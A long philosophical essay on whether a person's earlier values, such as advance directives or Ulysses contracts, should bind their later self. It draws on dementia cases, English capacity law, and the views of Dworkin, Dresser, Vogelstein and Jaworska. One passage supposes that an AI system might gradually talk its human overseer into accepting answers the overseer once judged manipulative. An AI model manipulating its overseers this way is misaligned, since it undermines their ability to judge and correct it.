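# Whether a person's earlier values should bind their later self

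## What would it mean for earlier values to bind a later self?

People sometimes try to settle in advance how others will treat them later, when they may think differently or be unable to think the matter through. They write instructions for doctors, name relatives to speak for them, or ask friends to hold them to a resolution. Philosophers, lawyers and clinicians disagree about how much such a decision should count once the person who made it wants something else. Here, the *earlier self* and the *later self* are the same person before and after a change in what they value. Some philosophers argue that after a large enough change there are two people, but these terms don't assume that.

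Margot Bentley, a Canadian nurse, had seen patients in the last stages of Alzheimer's disease and told her family she did not want that to happen to her. In 1991 she signed a statement before two witnesses, asking others to let her die if she had no reasonable hope of recovering from extreme disability. Her instructions included "no nourishment or liquids". By 2015 she was 83 and in the final stage of the disease. She had not spoken for about five years and did not seem to recognise anyone. At mealtimes the staff of her care home rested a spoon or glass on her lower lip. If she opened her mouth they fed her, and if she kept it closed after a couple of tries they stopped. Her husband and daughter wanted to honour the 1991 statement and asked the courts to end the feeding.

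They lost, first at trial and then on appeal. In *Bentley v. Maplewood Seniors Care Society* (2015), the Court of Appeal for British Columbia upheld the trial judge's finding that Mrs Bentley could still make this one decision, and that she was making it each time she opened her mouth. The burden of proof mattered a good deal, because the law presumed that she could decide and her family had not shown that her behaviour was a mere reflex. The 1991 statement was also less clear than it looks. The trial judge thought it more likely that she had meant to refuse a feeding tube than spoon-feeding, and her husband had since found another statement with different instructions. But Justice Newbury wrote that courts will look for a patient's wishes in the "here and now", despite prior directives, "whether clear or not". Mrs Bentley died in November 2016, according to the *Bentley Case Summary* of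 Toujours Vivant-Not Dead Yet, a Canadian group that opposes euthanasia.

The other well-known story in this debate is much older. In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to ruin. He stops his crew's ears with wax and has them tie him to the mast, with orders to tie him tighter if he begs for release. When he hears the song, he signals to the men to free him, but they tie him tighter and row on until the Sirens are out of earshot.

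A *Ulysses contract* is an arrangement of this kind, in which a person asks others to hold them to an earlier decision even if they later object. *Steering clear of Akrasia* (Brenna, Chen and colleagues, 2023), a review of such agreements in medicine, lists several other names for them, including "Odysseus transfers". Unlike Mrs Bentley, Ulysses foresaw his own objection and told the crew how to treat it. She had said what she did not want, but not what her carers should do if she later seemed willing to eat.

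### Capacity, and deciding for people who lack it

The Bentley judgment depended on *decision-making capacity*, the ability to understand, weigh and communicate a particular decision well enough that others must respect it. In England and Wales, under the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, a person lacks capacity in a matter if a permanent or temporary impairment of the mind or brain leaves them unable to do at least one of these: understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, or communicate a decision by any means. Everyone is presumed to have capacity, and an unwise choice does not by itself rebut that presumption.

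Philosophers and clinicians use a similar list. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision-Making Capacity* gives the elements as choice, understanding, appreciation and reasoning, where appreciation means grasping that the facts apply to oneself. Capacity is specific to each decision, so someone may be unable to weigh up an operation but able to choose what to eat. Wrongly treating a person as capable leaves them unprotected, while wrongly treating them as incapable takes away their power to run their own life. After a finding of incapacity, the person no longer has the final say, but their present wishes still matter.

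A patient who has lost the capacity to make decisions may have left an *advance directive*, an instruction made beforehand about how to treat them in that condition. Some directives only name a surrogate to decide for the patient, while others, often called living wills, state what the surrogate should do. Lawyers have developed two standards for decisions the directive does not settle. Under *substituted judgment*, the surrogate tries to decide as the patient would in the present circumstances if they were able to choose. Under *best interests*, the surrogate considers what would be good for the patient, traditionally in fairly generic terms such as comfort, freedom from pain and the recovery of lost abilities.

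The orthodox legal view ranks these. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* sets it out, the surrogate should:

1. follow an advance directive with substantive instructions, if there is one;
2. failing that, use substituted judgment, drawing on the patient's past decisions and values;
3. turn to best interests only if substituted judgment is impossible, because the patient never had capacity or because nobody knows enough about their values.

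Doctors must defer to a capable patient's choice even when they think it is a bad one, because respect for autonomy takes priority over the patient's welfare. If that priority still holds after the patient loses capacity, the patient's past decision should rank above anyone else's view of their welfare. *Precedent autonomy* is the claim that respecting a person's autonomy can require following a past decision that they no longer hold.

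However, no step in the ranking requires the surrogate to ask what the later self wants. Lawyers first developed it for patients who had lost consciousness, for example in a persistent vegetative state, and who therefore had no present wishes that could conflict with a directive. People with dementia, or after a stroke, often do have present wishes. English law differs somewhat. Apart from certain binding refusals, all decisions for a person without capacity rest on best interests, but the decision-maker has to consider the person's past *and* present wishes, along with the beliefs and values that would probably have influenced them. Substituted judgment is one part of best interests instead of ranking above it.

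### Three strengths of binding

People who disagree about whether earlier values "bind" a later self may mean different things by the word. An earlier view can be evidence of what the person wants now, a consideration with its own weight, or a decision that prevails. One way to tell these apart is to suppose that everyone knew for certain what the later self wants, and ask what role the earlier view would still have.

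If an earlier statement is only evidence of what the patient wants, it has no force once the patient expresses a clear present wish. A surrogate consults an old letter only because the patient can no longer explain themselves. Justice Newbury's remark about the "here and now" comes close to this position. Few people who write a directive think they are only providing evidence, but this is the least controversial use of one, and even those who reject precedent autonomy can accept it.

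An earlier view could have weight of its own and still be outweighed. Most past wishes have this status in England. The charity Mind, in its guide to the law, distinguishes advance decisions to refuse treatment, which are legally binding, from advance statements about other matters, which others should take into account. A request for a treatment can only be an advance statement, since no patient can compel a doctor to provide one, whether in advance or at the time. In *Advance Decisions*, the barrister Alex Ruck Keene (2026) collects cases in which a refusal also carries weight without being binding. In one, a man known as D signed a letter refusing invasive treatment that would only prolong a much reduced life, but it could not bind his doctors because no witness had signed it. An advance refusal also cannot prevent some psychiatric treatments that may be given without the patient's consent,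 although doctors should give it heavy weight.

If an earlier decision binds the later self, it settles the matter regardless of the later self's welfare. The *Mental Capacity Act 2005* gives a valid and applicable advance refusal the same effect as a refusal made, with capacity, when the question of treatment arises. A refusal of life-sustaining treatment must be in writing, signed and witnessed, and must state that it applies even if life is at risk. Hospitals that act against such a refusal can face legal claims. One hospital fed Brenda Grant for 22 months against the terms of her advance decision, and the hospital trust paid her family £45,000 to settle their claim.

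Yet even an advance refusal binds less tightly than Ulysses asked to be bound. It loses its validity if the person has "done anything else clearly inconsistent" with its remaining their fixed decision. The clearest case is a change of mind that the person never wrote down. A patient known as HE had refused blood transfusions in advance but later converted to Islam, giving up the faith behind the refusal. Words and acts that come after the loss of capacity are harder to deal with. Ruck Keene points out that a narrow reading of the statute would ignore them all. That would give a clear rule, but it would oblige doctors to withhold treatment from a patient who is begging for it.

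In *Re PW* (2021), Mr Justice Poole held that under English law, what a person says or does without capacity can undo their advance decision, provided the inconsistency is clear and not merely arguable. Fleeting remarks are probably not enough. In *Re QQ* (2016), another judge thought that a patient's occasional statements that she would accept treatment would not have invalidated a refusal on their own. Nor can a person rule out this kind of reversal in advance. One young woman with severe anorexia had written that nobody should read behaviour contrary to her directive as a change of mind, and the judge in her case would have held that instruction invalid.

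Ruck Keene is uneasy about how far this might go. A refusal also fails to apply if circumstances arise that the person did not anticipate and that would have changed their decision. Somebody could argue that the later self's contentment is always such a circumstance, since the earlier self had not expected it. He thinks this argument comes "perilously close" to replacing autonomy with paternalism. His concern is understandable, because if the argument were generally accepted, an advance decision would prevail only when nobody objected to it.

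### Four situations

How strongly an earlier view should bind a person may also depend on what has happened to them since. Four situations come up repeatedly, and writers often switch between them without saying so.

In one case, the later self has permanently lost capacity. A woman who prizes her intellect asks her doctors not to prolong her life if she develops dementia. Once she has it, she no longer cares about her intellect, and she enjoys gardening and music. She will never again be able to review her earlier decision, so her doctors cannot wait for her to judge it.

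In another kind of case, a person loses capacity and later regains it. Morton Winston and colleagues described a patient called J.S. in the *Hastings Center Report* in 1982, and Futility Closet's *The Ulysses Contract* (2014) retells the case. J.S. had agreed to take part in a trial of an experimental medication, but when he became ill he refused to go on. The research unit's lawyer decided that his earlier consent did not override the refusal, and the unit took him off the trial. Back on his usual antipsychotic drugs, he begged for another chance. In cases like this the person recovers and can judge the decision, and he may think it was wrong to respect his refusal. But a person can be ill and still have capacity. Spellecy's *Reviving Ulysses contracts* (2003) treats these contracts as designed to override the present request of a patient who is still *legally competent*, which is why psychiatric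 self-binding has been called paternalistic.

Ulysses himself keeps his capacity but is tempted. He knows who and where he is, and he can communicate. He expects to feel, for an hour or so, a desire that would ruin him if he acted on it. Most everyday self-binding is like this, as when someone who is trying to drink less asks a friend to keep the whisky.

The story in the *Odyssey* is more complicated than the example people take from it, however. The Sirens offer knowledge, promising that whoever listens will go on his way "not only charmed, but wiser". Thomas Van Nortwick and Rob Hardy, in the Dickinson College Commentaries (2024), connect the episode with the hero's restless curiosity about the world. If the promise were true, Ulysses at the mast would be asking for release because he had learned something, and his crew would be unable to tell because they had wax in their ears.

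In the remaining situation, the person has capacity and experience has changed them. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a young Russian socialist who will inherit large estates in several years. He intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent, and he makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks. Futility Closet's *Persons and Promises* (2016) reprints the passage in which he tells her to regard the man who asks as "his corrupted later self". His ideals do fade. Nothing suggests that the older man is confused or driven by a craving. He might well say that he has grown up, and no recovered self will come back later to settle the matter.

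Medical law follows a person's present decision as long as they have capacity. An English advance decision does not apply while the person can decide for themselves, and they can withdraw it at any time while they have capacity, without putting the withdrawal in writing. The young Russian could bind himself over land because a legal document and a promise gave someone else a veto, but he could not have bound himself over medical treatment in this way.

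### An overseer who changes their mind

A newer case is similar. An *overseer* is a person whose judgments are used to evaluate, train or correct an AI system. Suppose an overseer starts the job with firm views about which of the system's answers are manipulative, or which decisions it should leave to people. After eight months of daily work with it, the overseer looks at the same answers and finds most of them acceptable. The early judgments may have come from unfamiliarity, and the later ones may be better informed. Or perhaps the system has gradually talked the overseer into accepting its answers, or the overseer has simply got used to it. Someone has to decide whether the *unexposed judgments*, those made before extended interaction with AI, should be treated as evidence of what the overseer really thinks, carry weight of their own, or prevail. The decision affects other people as well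 as the overseer, because the views that win will shape how the system treats them.

The overseer seems to resemble Parfit's Russian, whom experience has changed but who has kept their capacity, although a critic might compare the overseer to a sailor listening to the Sirens. Most of the literature concerns people who have lost capacity. *That was just your life* (Vulliermet and Kenis, 2024) describes a debate in dementia ethics that centres on the moral authority of advance directives, and much of the philosophical work on surrogate decisions likewise sets an earlier self with capacity against a later self without it. Ronald Dworkin's defence of precedent autonomy, the most influential one, depends on the later self having lost the ability to lead a life by their own values, which nobody supposes is true of a person who has spent eight months at work.

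## Why would an earlier decision have any authority?

Ronald Dworkin, a legal philosopher at Oxford and New York University, defended precedent autonomy first in a short paper, *Autonomy and the Demented Self* (1986), and then in his book *Life's Dominion* (1993). In the paper, he concluded that a person's right to autonomy includes the power to have life-prolonging treatment withheld later, even if they plead for it once they have dementia. His argument starts from the more basic question of why anyone should respect a choice they think is bad for the person making it.

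### Why respect a bad choice?

A common answer is that people generally know their own interests better than anyone else does. A doctor who thinks a patient has misjudged their own good is sometimes right, but experience suggests such doctors are usually wrong. People therefore do better in the long run with a general right to decide for themselves. Dworkin called this the *evidentiary view* of autonomy.

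The evidentiary view gives advance directives little support. A healthy woman of 50 who writes instructions about severe dementia has never had it. As Dworkin put it, people are not the best judges of their interests in circumstances they have never encountered, where their preferences will "undoubtedly have changed". Her later carers may well know more about her life with dementia than she did when she wrote the instructions. But the view doesn't favour her later choices either, because someone with serious dementia is unlikely to judge their own interests better than a specialist would. If this view gave the only reason to respect autonomy, the decision would pass to whoever could best judge her welfare.

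Dworkin thought the evidentiary view failed even for people with full capacity. Many smokers would prefer not to smoke and don't believe it is good for them, yet others have no right to stop them. A patient may also refuse a treatment they know they need because other people need it more. A defender of the view could say that any general rule has to tolerate exceptions like the smoker. The patient is harder to explain this way, since they aren't trying to serve their own interests at all.

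Dworkin preferred the *integrity view*, on which autonomy makes each person responsible for shaping their life by their own character and convictions. A man may refuse a life-saving amputation because he believes he would find life without his legs intolerable. His doctors accept the refusal because the life is his to shape, even if he is wrong about how he would feel. This right protects his ability to direct his life, and he keeps it even if he uses that ability inconsistently or badly.

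For Dworkin, the right to autonomy depended on a general ability to see particular choices as part of a whole life, which is much broader than the capacity to make a particular decision. On his view, a person with mild dementia keeps the right if their choices are fairly stable and fit their earlier character. A person with serious dementia has lost it, however firmly they express each wish. The right does not return during lucid spells if they want something different in each one, because the ability has to extend over time. So even if Mrs Bentley could decide whether to eat, as the judge found, Dworkin would not have counted opening her mouth as an exercise of autonomy.

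The integrity view offers a good case for following advance directives. Someone who writes one is judging how their life as a whole should go, which is the kind of judgment autonomy protects. They may think that years of dementia would damage the character of that life. If they could not prevent this, they would control only part of their life. It also matters less that they have never experienced dementia, because they are not mainly predicting how much they would enjoy living with it.

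### The Jehovah's Witness

Still, autonomy might protect only a person's present decisions. Dworkin tested this with an imaginary Jehovah's Witness, whose religion forbids blood transfusions. The man signs a formal document saying that he should not be given one, even if he later asks for it out of weakness. When he needs blood to survive, he pleads for it while he still has the capacity to decide. Dworkin did not think that respect for the man's autonomy required anyone to ignore the plea.

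There are two possible explanations for why the man's plea cancels his earlier refusal. One is that past decisions are only ever evidence of what someone wants now, and the plea shows that this evidence is out of date. In that case, Dworkin wrote, precedent autonomy is "an illusion". The other is that the plea is a new exercise of autonomy by a man still in charge of his life.

To separate these explanations, Dworkin changed the story. The accident that makes the transfusion necessary also deranges the man, and he demands blood. If his past decision is only evidence of his present wish, the doctors should give him the blood, because he wants it. If only a fresh exercise of autonomy can cancel his refusal, the refusal stands. Dworkin supposed that the man would regain capacity after a transfusion and be appalled, because he believed a transfusion was much worse for him than dying. Dworkin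 thought that giving him the blood in that case would violate his autonomy.

Somebody might object that the doctors are deferring to the man's future regret. Dworkin therefore added another version, in which the man has capacity when he pleads but everyone is confident he will be appalled tomorrow, and in that case Dworkin would give him the blood. The table compares Dworkin's judgments with what each explanation implies.

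| When the man asks for blood | Past decisions are only evidence | Only a fresh exercise of autonomy cancels the refusal | Future regret decides | Dworkin's judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He has capacity, and nobody predicts regret | Give it | Give it | Give it | Give it |
| He is deranged and will be appalled when he recovers | Give it | Withhold it | Withhold it | Withhold it |
| He has capacity but will be appalled tomorrow | Give it | Give it | Withhold it | Give it |

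Of these explanations, only the need for a new autonomous decision to override the earlier one fits all three of Dworkin's judgments. He concluded that others must respect a person's past decisions about how to be treated if they develop dementia, even if those decisions contradict what the person now wants.

However, the cases don't quite establish this. The last version shows that future regret is not enough to override a plea, but regret might still be necessary. Perhaps doctors should override a plea only if the person lacks capacity now and would later be appalled if the doctors gave in. This rule also fits all three judgments, but it would not justify overriding the plea of someone with permanent dementia, who will never recover and look back. Dworkin thought the man's regret mattered only because it confirmed that he had not changed his mind while he still had capacity. He may be right,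 but showing this would require a case in which the person never recovers, and such a case would be very close to the one in dispute.

Dworkin admitted that his argument had "austere consequences". Many people would be outraged if doctors followed a document signed years before and let a patient die who was begging to live. Dworkin held that the patient's right to autonomy required this. Others might be unable to refuse the patient treatment, or might have good reasons to provide it, but treating the patient would violate that right. His conclusion is about what the right to autonomy requires, and it allows that other considerations might outweigh it.

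### Two limits on the argument

Dworkin accepted that a person who is still in charge of their life can cancel an earlier decision at any time, even out of weakness. He thought that someone who fails to live up to their convictions under great temptation still exercises autonomy, unlike someone who has lost the ability to live by convictions at all. He compared his Witness to Ulysses, who wants to be tied to the mast. If the Sirens only tempt Ulysses, his crew cannot use Dworkin's argument to justify keeping him there. Parfit's Russian could not use it against his older self either, since the older man can still direct his own life.

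The other limit is that the person must actually have made a decision, with circumstances like the present ones in mind. Dworkin illustrated this with *In re Spring*, a 1980 Massachusetts case. Earle Spring was 78 and senile but conscious, and he needed dialysis to stay alive. He sometimes resisted it, and staff had to sedate him heavily. His wife and son said he would have wanted to stop, and the state's highest court allowed it, although doctors testified that he might live another five years. The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser points out in *Life, Death, and Incompetent Patients* (1986) that the court cited no clear evidence of his earlier wishes. He had accepted dialysis while he apparently still had capacity, and according to press reports he had told his nurses that he wanted to live.

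Spring's family had argued that he used to be vigorous and loved physical activities he could no longer do. Dworkin denied that an inference like this could invoke a right to autonomy. The right lets a person construct their own life, so relatives can't exercise it by constructing the life they find most consistent with the person's character. Their knowledge of the patient could serve only as evidence of his best interests.

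This requirement excludes most people with dementia, who have never made a decision of this kind. It also conflicts with the orthodox ranking of substituted judgment above best interests, because Dworkin thought guesses about what a patient would have chosen belong under best interests. Even a written directive may not meet the requirement. If Mrs Bentley had only feeding tubes in mind, she had made no decision about spoon-feeding.

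### Interests that a person no longer cares about

In 1986, Dworkin thought that respecting a directive could conflict with the patient's best interests. In *Life's Dominion*, he argued that the conflict was only apparent. He distinguished *experiential interests* in how life feels, such as enjoying a meal or avoiding boredom, from *critical interests* in life going as one's values require. Matilda Carter (2022), in *Advance Directives*, quotes his description of critical interests as those whose satisfaction makes a person's life "genuinely better".

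The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses two examples to show how differently these interests depend on time. A woman who loved playing with dolls as a child gains nothing from being given one now unless she would still enjoy it. But a sailor may want his beautiful wooden boat to survive even if he isn't there to see it, so his friends can still preserve it for his sake after he dies. Dworkin thought doctors can likewise serve a woman's interest in avoiding what she saw as the indignity of dementia, even if she no longer understands it.

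Dworkin also held that the critical interests a person defined while she could direct her life remain her own, and her most important ones, for as long as she is the same person. Carter quotes him as writing that once she has serious dementia, she has "no contemporary opinion" about these interests, so her earlier opinion is the one to follow. Dworkin applied this to an imagined directive signed by Margo, a cheerful woman with Alzheimer's disease, and concluded that her welfare and her autonomy were both reasons to follow it.

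The argument from critical interests could apply to people who never wrote a directive, since their families may know very well what they valued. But it gives the earlier self less control. A person's other interests can outweigh their critical ones, whereas Dworkin thought the point of a right to autonomy was to let people decide even against their own interests.

### Decisions that affect only the future

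Dresser rejected the idea that past preferences should come first. She argued that people decide what makes life worth living in light of their present abilities and activities, and often revise their view after an illness or injury. They can make new decisions to reflect that revision only while they have capacity, so after they lose it, an old directive may no longer suit the life they have. People who have lost capacity also can't value having once made a choice, so they get no present benefit when others follow it, and following it may harm them.

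Following an earlier decision can harm a patient who once refused treatment but now enjoys life, or one who asked for every possible treatment but now finds it a torment. The New Jersey Supreme Court had stated in *In re Conroy* (1985) that treatment should continue even for a patient in severe pain if the patient had earlier asked to be kept alive regardless. Dresser proposed that surrogates should consider the patient's present interests instead. She argued that a surrogate can change only what happens from now on, so it makes little sense to serve interests the patient used to have. She also argued that the patient may in some cases have become a different person, but her objection to relying on past interests doesn't depend on this.

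A defender of Dworkin can answer with the example of the sailor's boat. The sailor's friends can't change the past, but what they do now still affects whether something he cared about happens. If critical interests work this way, a surrogate who follows a directive is doing something for the patient, not just being loyal to a person who is gone.

Whether the answer works depends on what makes a life go well. Eric Vogelstein points out in *Autonomy and the Moral Authority of Advance Directives* that many theories of well-being leave no room for critical interests. A patient gains nothing from having her directive followed if her well-being is the balance of pleasure over pain, or her satisfaction with her life as a whole, or getting what she wants while she wants it. Even if critical interests exist, they have to outweigh her interest in continuing a life she enjoys. And there must be some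 limit to what they can outweigh, which Vogelstein illustrates with a case where refusing treatment would lead to a year of unrelenting agony before death.

The boat is also an unusually easy case, because the dead sailor loses nothing if it is preserved, whereas a woman with dementia would lose her present life if others honored her earlier critical interests. The example makes it plausible that her past values still matter to what is good for her, but it gives no reason to think that they justify this loss.

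### Desires that have lapsed

Vogelstein also objects to the argument from autonomy itself. He argues that respecting someone's autonomy means honouring the strongest of the desires they now hold with capacity. He describes Jane, who has severe dementia and enjoys games and television. She develops an infection that antibiotics would easily cure, but years ago she signed a directive refusing all life-saving treatment if she became severely demented. She has since lost the values behind the directive, and she has no desires about the treatment that she holds with capacity. Vogelstein concludes that her autonomy is not at stake, so the decision should rest on other considerations, such as her welfare.

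Vogelstein's main argument is an analogy. Jim orders a blue car because to him the colour stands for all that is good and holy. The next day, a rare illness leaves him colour-blind for life and wipes out his concept of colour, so he no longer has any desire that a blue car would satisfy or frustrate. That night, while he is incapacitated, the dealer phones his wife Anne, who must confirm the special paint at once or lose the chance. Vogelstein thinks Anne clearly would not violate Jim's autonomy by letting the blue paint go. If Jim's lapsed desire doesn't count, Jane's shouldn't either.

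Vogelstein can also explain the case of the deranged Jehovah's Witness. People don't lose their desires when they fall asleep, and he argues that temporary derangement is similar. The Witness still has his desire to avoid transfusions, although he can't feel or act on it, which is why it seems to return when he recovers. Doctors who withhold blood are therefore respecting a desire he has now. Dworkin denied that the man was like a sleeper, because he actively demands the transfusion. But a delirious person can demand something while still having a settled aversion to it. If Vogelstein is right, Dworkin's judgment about the Witness is correct but doesn't carry over to someone who has permanently lost the desire.

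John K. Davis, a philosopher who has defended precedent autonomy at length, argues against this. According to Vogelstein, Davis claims that former desires seem not to count only because, in ordinary life, a new desire has nearly always replaced them. Someone who once wanted to go to every Red Sox game may now prefer to spend the evening with their family. Jane has not replaced her old desire with a new one held with capacity. Vogelstein replies that Jim has no replacement desire either, and people still don't think Anne owes him a blue car.

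Davis gave a fuller account in his doctoral dissertation, *Precedent Autonomy, Surviving Interests, and Advance Medical Decisionmaking* (2001). He compared sleep with progressively greater losses and argued that an interest can survive dementia, as it survives sleep, provided the person would still care about its object if they were able to care. An intention, however, lasts only while the person is disposed to affirm it consciously. Davis therefore needed another reason to follow a directive, and he found it in what he called a person's "most-inclusive" preference about which of their competing preferences to satisfy.

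Suppose a woman does not want to live with dementia, but expects that she might be content once she has it. She considers both possibilities and prefers that her earlier wish prevail. While she has capacity, her latest preference will almost always be her most inclusive one, because she can take her earlier views into account. After she loses capacity, the earlier preference may be the last one she formed after considering both views. Davis concluded that others should follow it even though it is no longer current.

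This account fits both of Dworkin's limits, because someone who changes their mind while still capable forms a new most-inclusive preference, and someone who never considered the conflict has none to follow. It also reveals a weakness in the story about Jim, who never decided what should happen if he lost the concept of blue. Vogelstein considers an amended story in which Jim foresees his illness and insists on a blue car anyway. He accepts that many people might then side with the earlier Jim, but he distrusts their reaction because people want their own directives followed. He also argues that whether a lapsed desire counts should not depend on what the desire was for.

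Vogelstein's worry about bias is reasonable, but his other argument is less convincing, because promises and contracts often depend on whether somebody provided for what happened. The amended story is the fairer comparison with Jane, who did say what she wanted in this situation, and it supports Vogelstein much less than the original does.

Davis's test for surviving interests relies on what a patient would care about "if they could", which has no single answer until someone settles which abilities and memories to give back. Carter describes two ways to imagine Margo reflecting on her wishes. If she regained the outlook she had before her illness, she would reject her present preferences. If she kept her dementia and gained only the ability to reflect, Carter thinks she would be more likely to reject the directive. Carter favours the second version, since Margo will always have dementia.

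Vogelstein's objection is narrow. He accepts that doctors should follow the directives of patients who are unconscious or delirious, or who have moderate dementia and still hold the relevant desires. He also grants that respect for a person may be a reason to give some weight to desires they have lost. He denies only that these lost desires have the special force of autonomy, which would require doctors to let a happy and otherwise healthy patient die.

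### Does integrity require obedience?

In *Advance decisions in dementia*, a student essay in the *Journal of Medical Ethics*, George Gillett (2018) challenges Dworkin on different grounds. He accepts that people with serious dementia can't shape a life in Dworkin's sense. But he argues that autonomy may be valuable to different patients for different reasons, and that people with dementia may have some right to make choices now because choosing gives them a sense of liberty. He also argues that respect for integrity, as Dworkin understood it, doesn't require following an earlier decision.

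Dworkin's defenders can accept that everyday choices deserve protection and still hold that choices expressing a person's values matter in a different way from mere preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests this reply to a similar argument from Seana Shiffrin. On this view, a woman with dementia could choose her own clothes and meals while her directive governed the larger medical decisions. This compromise works for many treatments, but it fails when following the directive would end her life, because she would lose her everyday choices too.

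Gillett's claim about integrity is also somewhat persuasive. A life can be coherent even if its last few years don't go to plan. Agnieszka Jaworska, writing in the same encyclopedia, argues that a period of senility at the end can do only limited damage to an otherwise successful life story. Carter doubts that overall integrity is a sensible aim. At eighteen, Carter sang in a band and was certain that life would be incomplete without a chance at a career in music, but later stopped believing this. Carter argues that if this change is compatible with integrity, so is the change that dementia brings. A stricter standard that ruled out both would also treat much ordinary growth as a loss of integrity.

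Dworkin could reply that he was protecting people's ability to shape their lives, whether or not they do it well. One unwanted transfusion might do little harm to the story of a capable Witness's life, but his doctors still have no right to force it on him. Carter also gave up music after thinking about it, whereas people with dementia change without having thought the change through. This defends the directive better than the claim that dementia would spoil the life as a whole. But it depends entirely on the person's authority to decide, and Dworkin still has to show that this authority lasts after the person can no longer use it.

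## Should a directive prevail over a contented person with dementia?

Andrew Firlik was a medical student when he met Margo, a 55-year-old woman with Alzheimer's disease. Carter recounts that she painted the same picture every day, read her mystery novel in no apparent order and seemed unable to remember anyone's name. She also listened to the same songs again and again, according to *The problem of value change* (Sergeant, 2024). Firlik had not expected anyone to enjoy such a life, but he described Margo as "carefree, always cheerful" and "undeniably one of the happiest people" he had known (quoted in Milford, 2025, *Losing persons*).

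Dworkin asked readers to imagine that Margo had signed a directive years earlier, while she had capacity. It said that if she developed Alzheimer's disease, doctors should not treat her for any other life-threatening illness, and that if she caught one, someone should kill her "as soon and as painlessly as possible". Firlik's observations are good evidence that a person with advanced dementia can be happy, but they don't show how people who feel strongly enough to write such a directive will fare later, because Dworkin made the directive up.

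Dworkin concluded that others should follow Margo's directive, and that overriding it would be "an unacceptable form of moral paternalism". If she caught pneumonia, her doctors would have to withhold oral antibiotics, and she would lose a life she was enjoying. Dworkin thought her critical interests mattered more to her welfare than enjoyment did, so he didn't regard this as sacrificing her welfare to her autonomy. Hawkins (2014), in *Well-Being, Time, and Dementia*, disputes this and defends the older view that concern for the patient may conflict with respect for her directive. On that view, someone could accept that Margo would be better off with the antibiotics and still think her doctors should withhold them, but they would have to admit that they were asking her to bear a loss.

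### Present enjoyment and uninformed refusals

Dresser (1995), in *Dworkin on Dementia*, argued that carers should sometimes disregard a directive to hasten death while the patient can still enjoy and take part in life. She wanted them to weigh the patient's present interests, meaning the pain, distress, pleasure and enjoyment that the patient would actually experience. These interests clearly favour giving Margo the tablets, because they would cause her almost no discomfort and she would go back to her painting.

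In *Treatment Decisions for Dementia Patients*, Dresser (2004) discusses patients who left no clear directive, and suggests that a family should not be free to refuse oral antibiotics for someone with mild dementia who still enjoys many activities and relationships. Major surgery or chemotherapy for a patient with moderate dementia is much harder to decide, because the patient may be unable to understand or remember why she is in discomfort. A patient's present experience can therefore be a reason to withhold treatment as well as a reason to give it.

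Dresser was also wary of appeals to dignity. *Advance directives as a tool to respect patients' values and preferences* reports her view that dignity and privacy, which matter to the well-being of most capable adults, may make no difference to a patient with severe mental impairment. If Margo can't feel humiliated, Dresser would not count humiliation as a burden on her. She feared that counting it would let comfortable, contented patients go untreated because other people found their lives undignified.

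Dresser's other main doubt concerns what people know when they write a directive. In her slides *Advance Care Planning*, she gives barriers to informed choice and people's poor ability to predict life with dementia as reasons to limit such directives. A capable patient who refuses an operation will usually have talked to a doctor about it, whereas a healthy person can fill in a form about dementia without talking to anyone, relying on whatever they have read or seen. Vulliermet and Kenis argue that much of this material is misleading. Popular accounts tend to show dementia at its most severe, but the condition varies a great deal. For example, some people mainly lose words, while others mainly lose memories.

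Emily Walsh takes this doubt further. She thinks dementia is a *transformative experience*, one whose character people can't know beforehand and which changes what they value. Wijsbek and Nys (2022), in *On the Authority of Advance Euthanasia Directives for People with Severe Dementia*, reply that people are less ignorant than this suggests. They can talk to relatives in the early stages of the disease and watch how relatives in the later stages behave. Some people with dementia are happy, but many are not, and Wijsbek and Nys think it reasonable to plan for the more likely outcome. People who write directives have often seen more of dementia than most. Pope, Brodoff and colleagues (2025), in *New VSED Advance Directive*, describe Cindy, a palliative care doctor who had treated patients with dementia and whose parents had both died with it, so it would be hard to dismiss her refusal as the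 product of bleak films.

Wijsbek and Nys also point out that some people object to losing their understanding or failing to recognise the people they love, and are not predicting that they will be miserable. The Dutch philosopher Govert den Hartogh wrote that the prospect of being happy with the *Teletubbies*, a television programme for toddlers, would for him be the "culmination" of the horror of dementia. If he became as cheerful as Margo, that would not show that he had been wrong about how he would feel.

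Dresser's doubt about how well informed people are when they sign directives is strong against some directives and weak against others. If a woman refused treatment because she expected to be frightened and in pain, and she is neither, her reason for refusing no longer applies. Her carers could treat her without overruling anything she cared about. If she wrote that she wanted no treatment even if she seemed happy, she had already allowed for her happiness. Dworkin never says which kind of directive Margo signed, and people's reactions to her case may depend on which they imagine. But the harm to Margo is the same in both cases, because she loses her painting and her music whether or not she foresaw that she would enjoy them.

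### Patients who can still value things

Den Hartogh's remark assumes that contentment is all that remains. Jaworska (1999), in *Respecting the Margins of Agency*, thought this was often false. She accepted much of Dworkin's reasoning but rejected a premise in each of his two main arguments. His argument from welfare assumes that people with dementia can no longer form critical interests, and his argument from autonomy assumes that they have lost the capacity for autonomy.

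One of Jaworska's examples, taken from the work of the psychologist Steven Sabat, is a patient with Alzheimer's disease who took part in research to help others. On her account, valuing something differs from simply wanting it, as one might want a biscuit, in three ways. A person who values something thinks they are right to do so, ties it to their sense of their own worth, and cares about achieving it apart from how it makes them feel. Suppose the researchers had secretly thrown away the patient's results but made every session pleasant. The patient would have failed to help others, whereas someone who only wanted a nice afternoon would have lost nothing.

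The *capacity to value* is the ability to hold something as good or important, and not merely to want it. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jaworska explains that Dworkin's idea of autonomy combines this capacity with the ability to put one's values into practice. Dementia can take away the second ability but leave the first. A man in the middle stages of Alzheimer's disease may be sure that helping others is good, but be too confused from minute to minute to work out how to do it. Dworkin would say that he can no longer govern his own life. Jaworska thinks that his values still have authority and that his surrogate should work out how to act on them.

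Jaworska's view could change the outcome for someone who signed a directive. She imagines a woman who once valued independence above everything and firmly opposed prolonging her life if she developed Alzheimer's disease. Now that the woman has the disease, she no longer cares about independence but still values her ties to her family, which gives her a strong interest in living. Jaworska holds that the woman's surrogate may set her earlier interests aside, although philosophers disagree about how much authority a change of values has when illness causes it.

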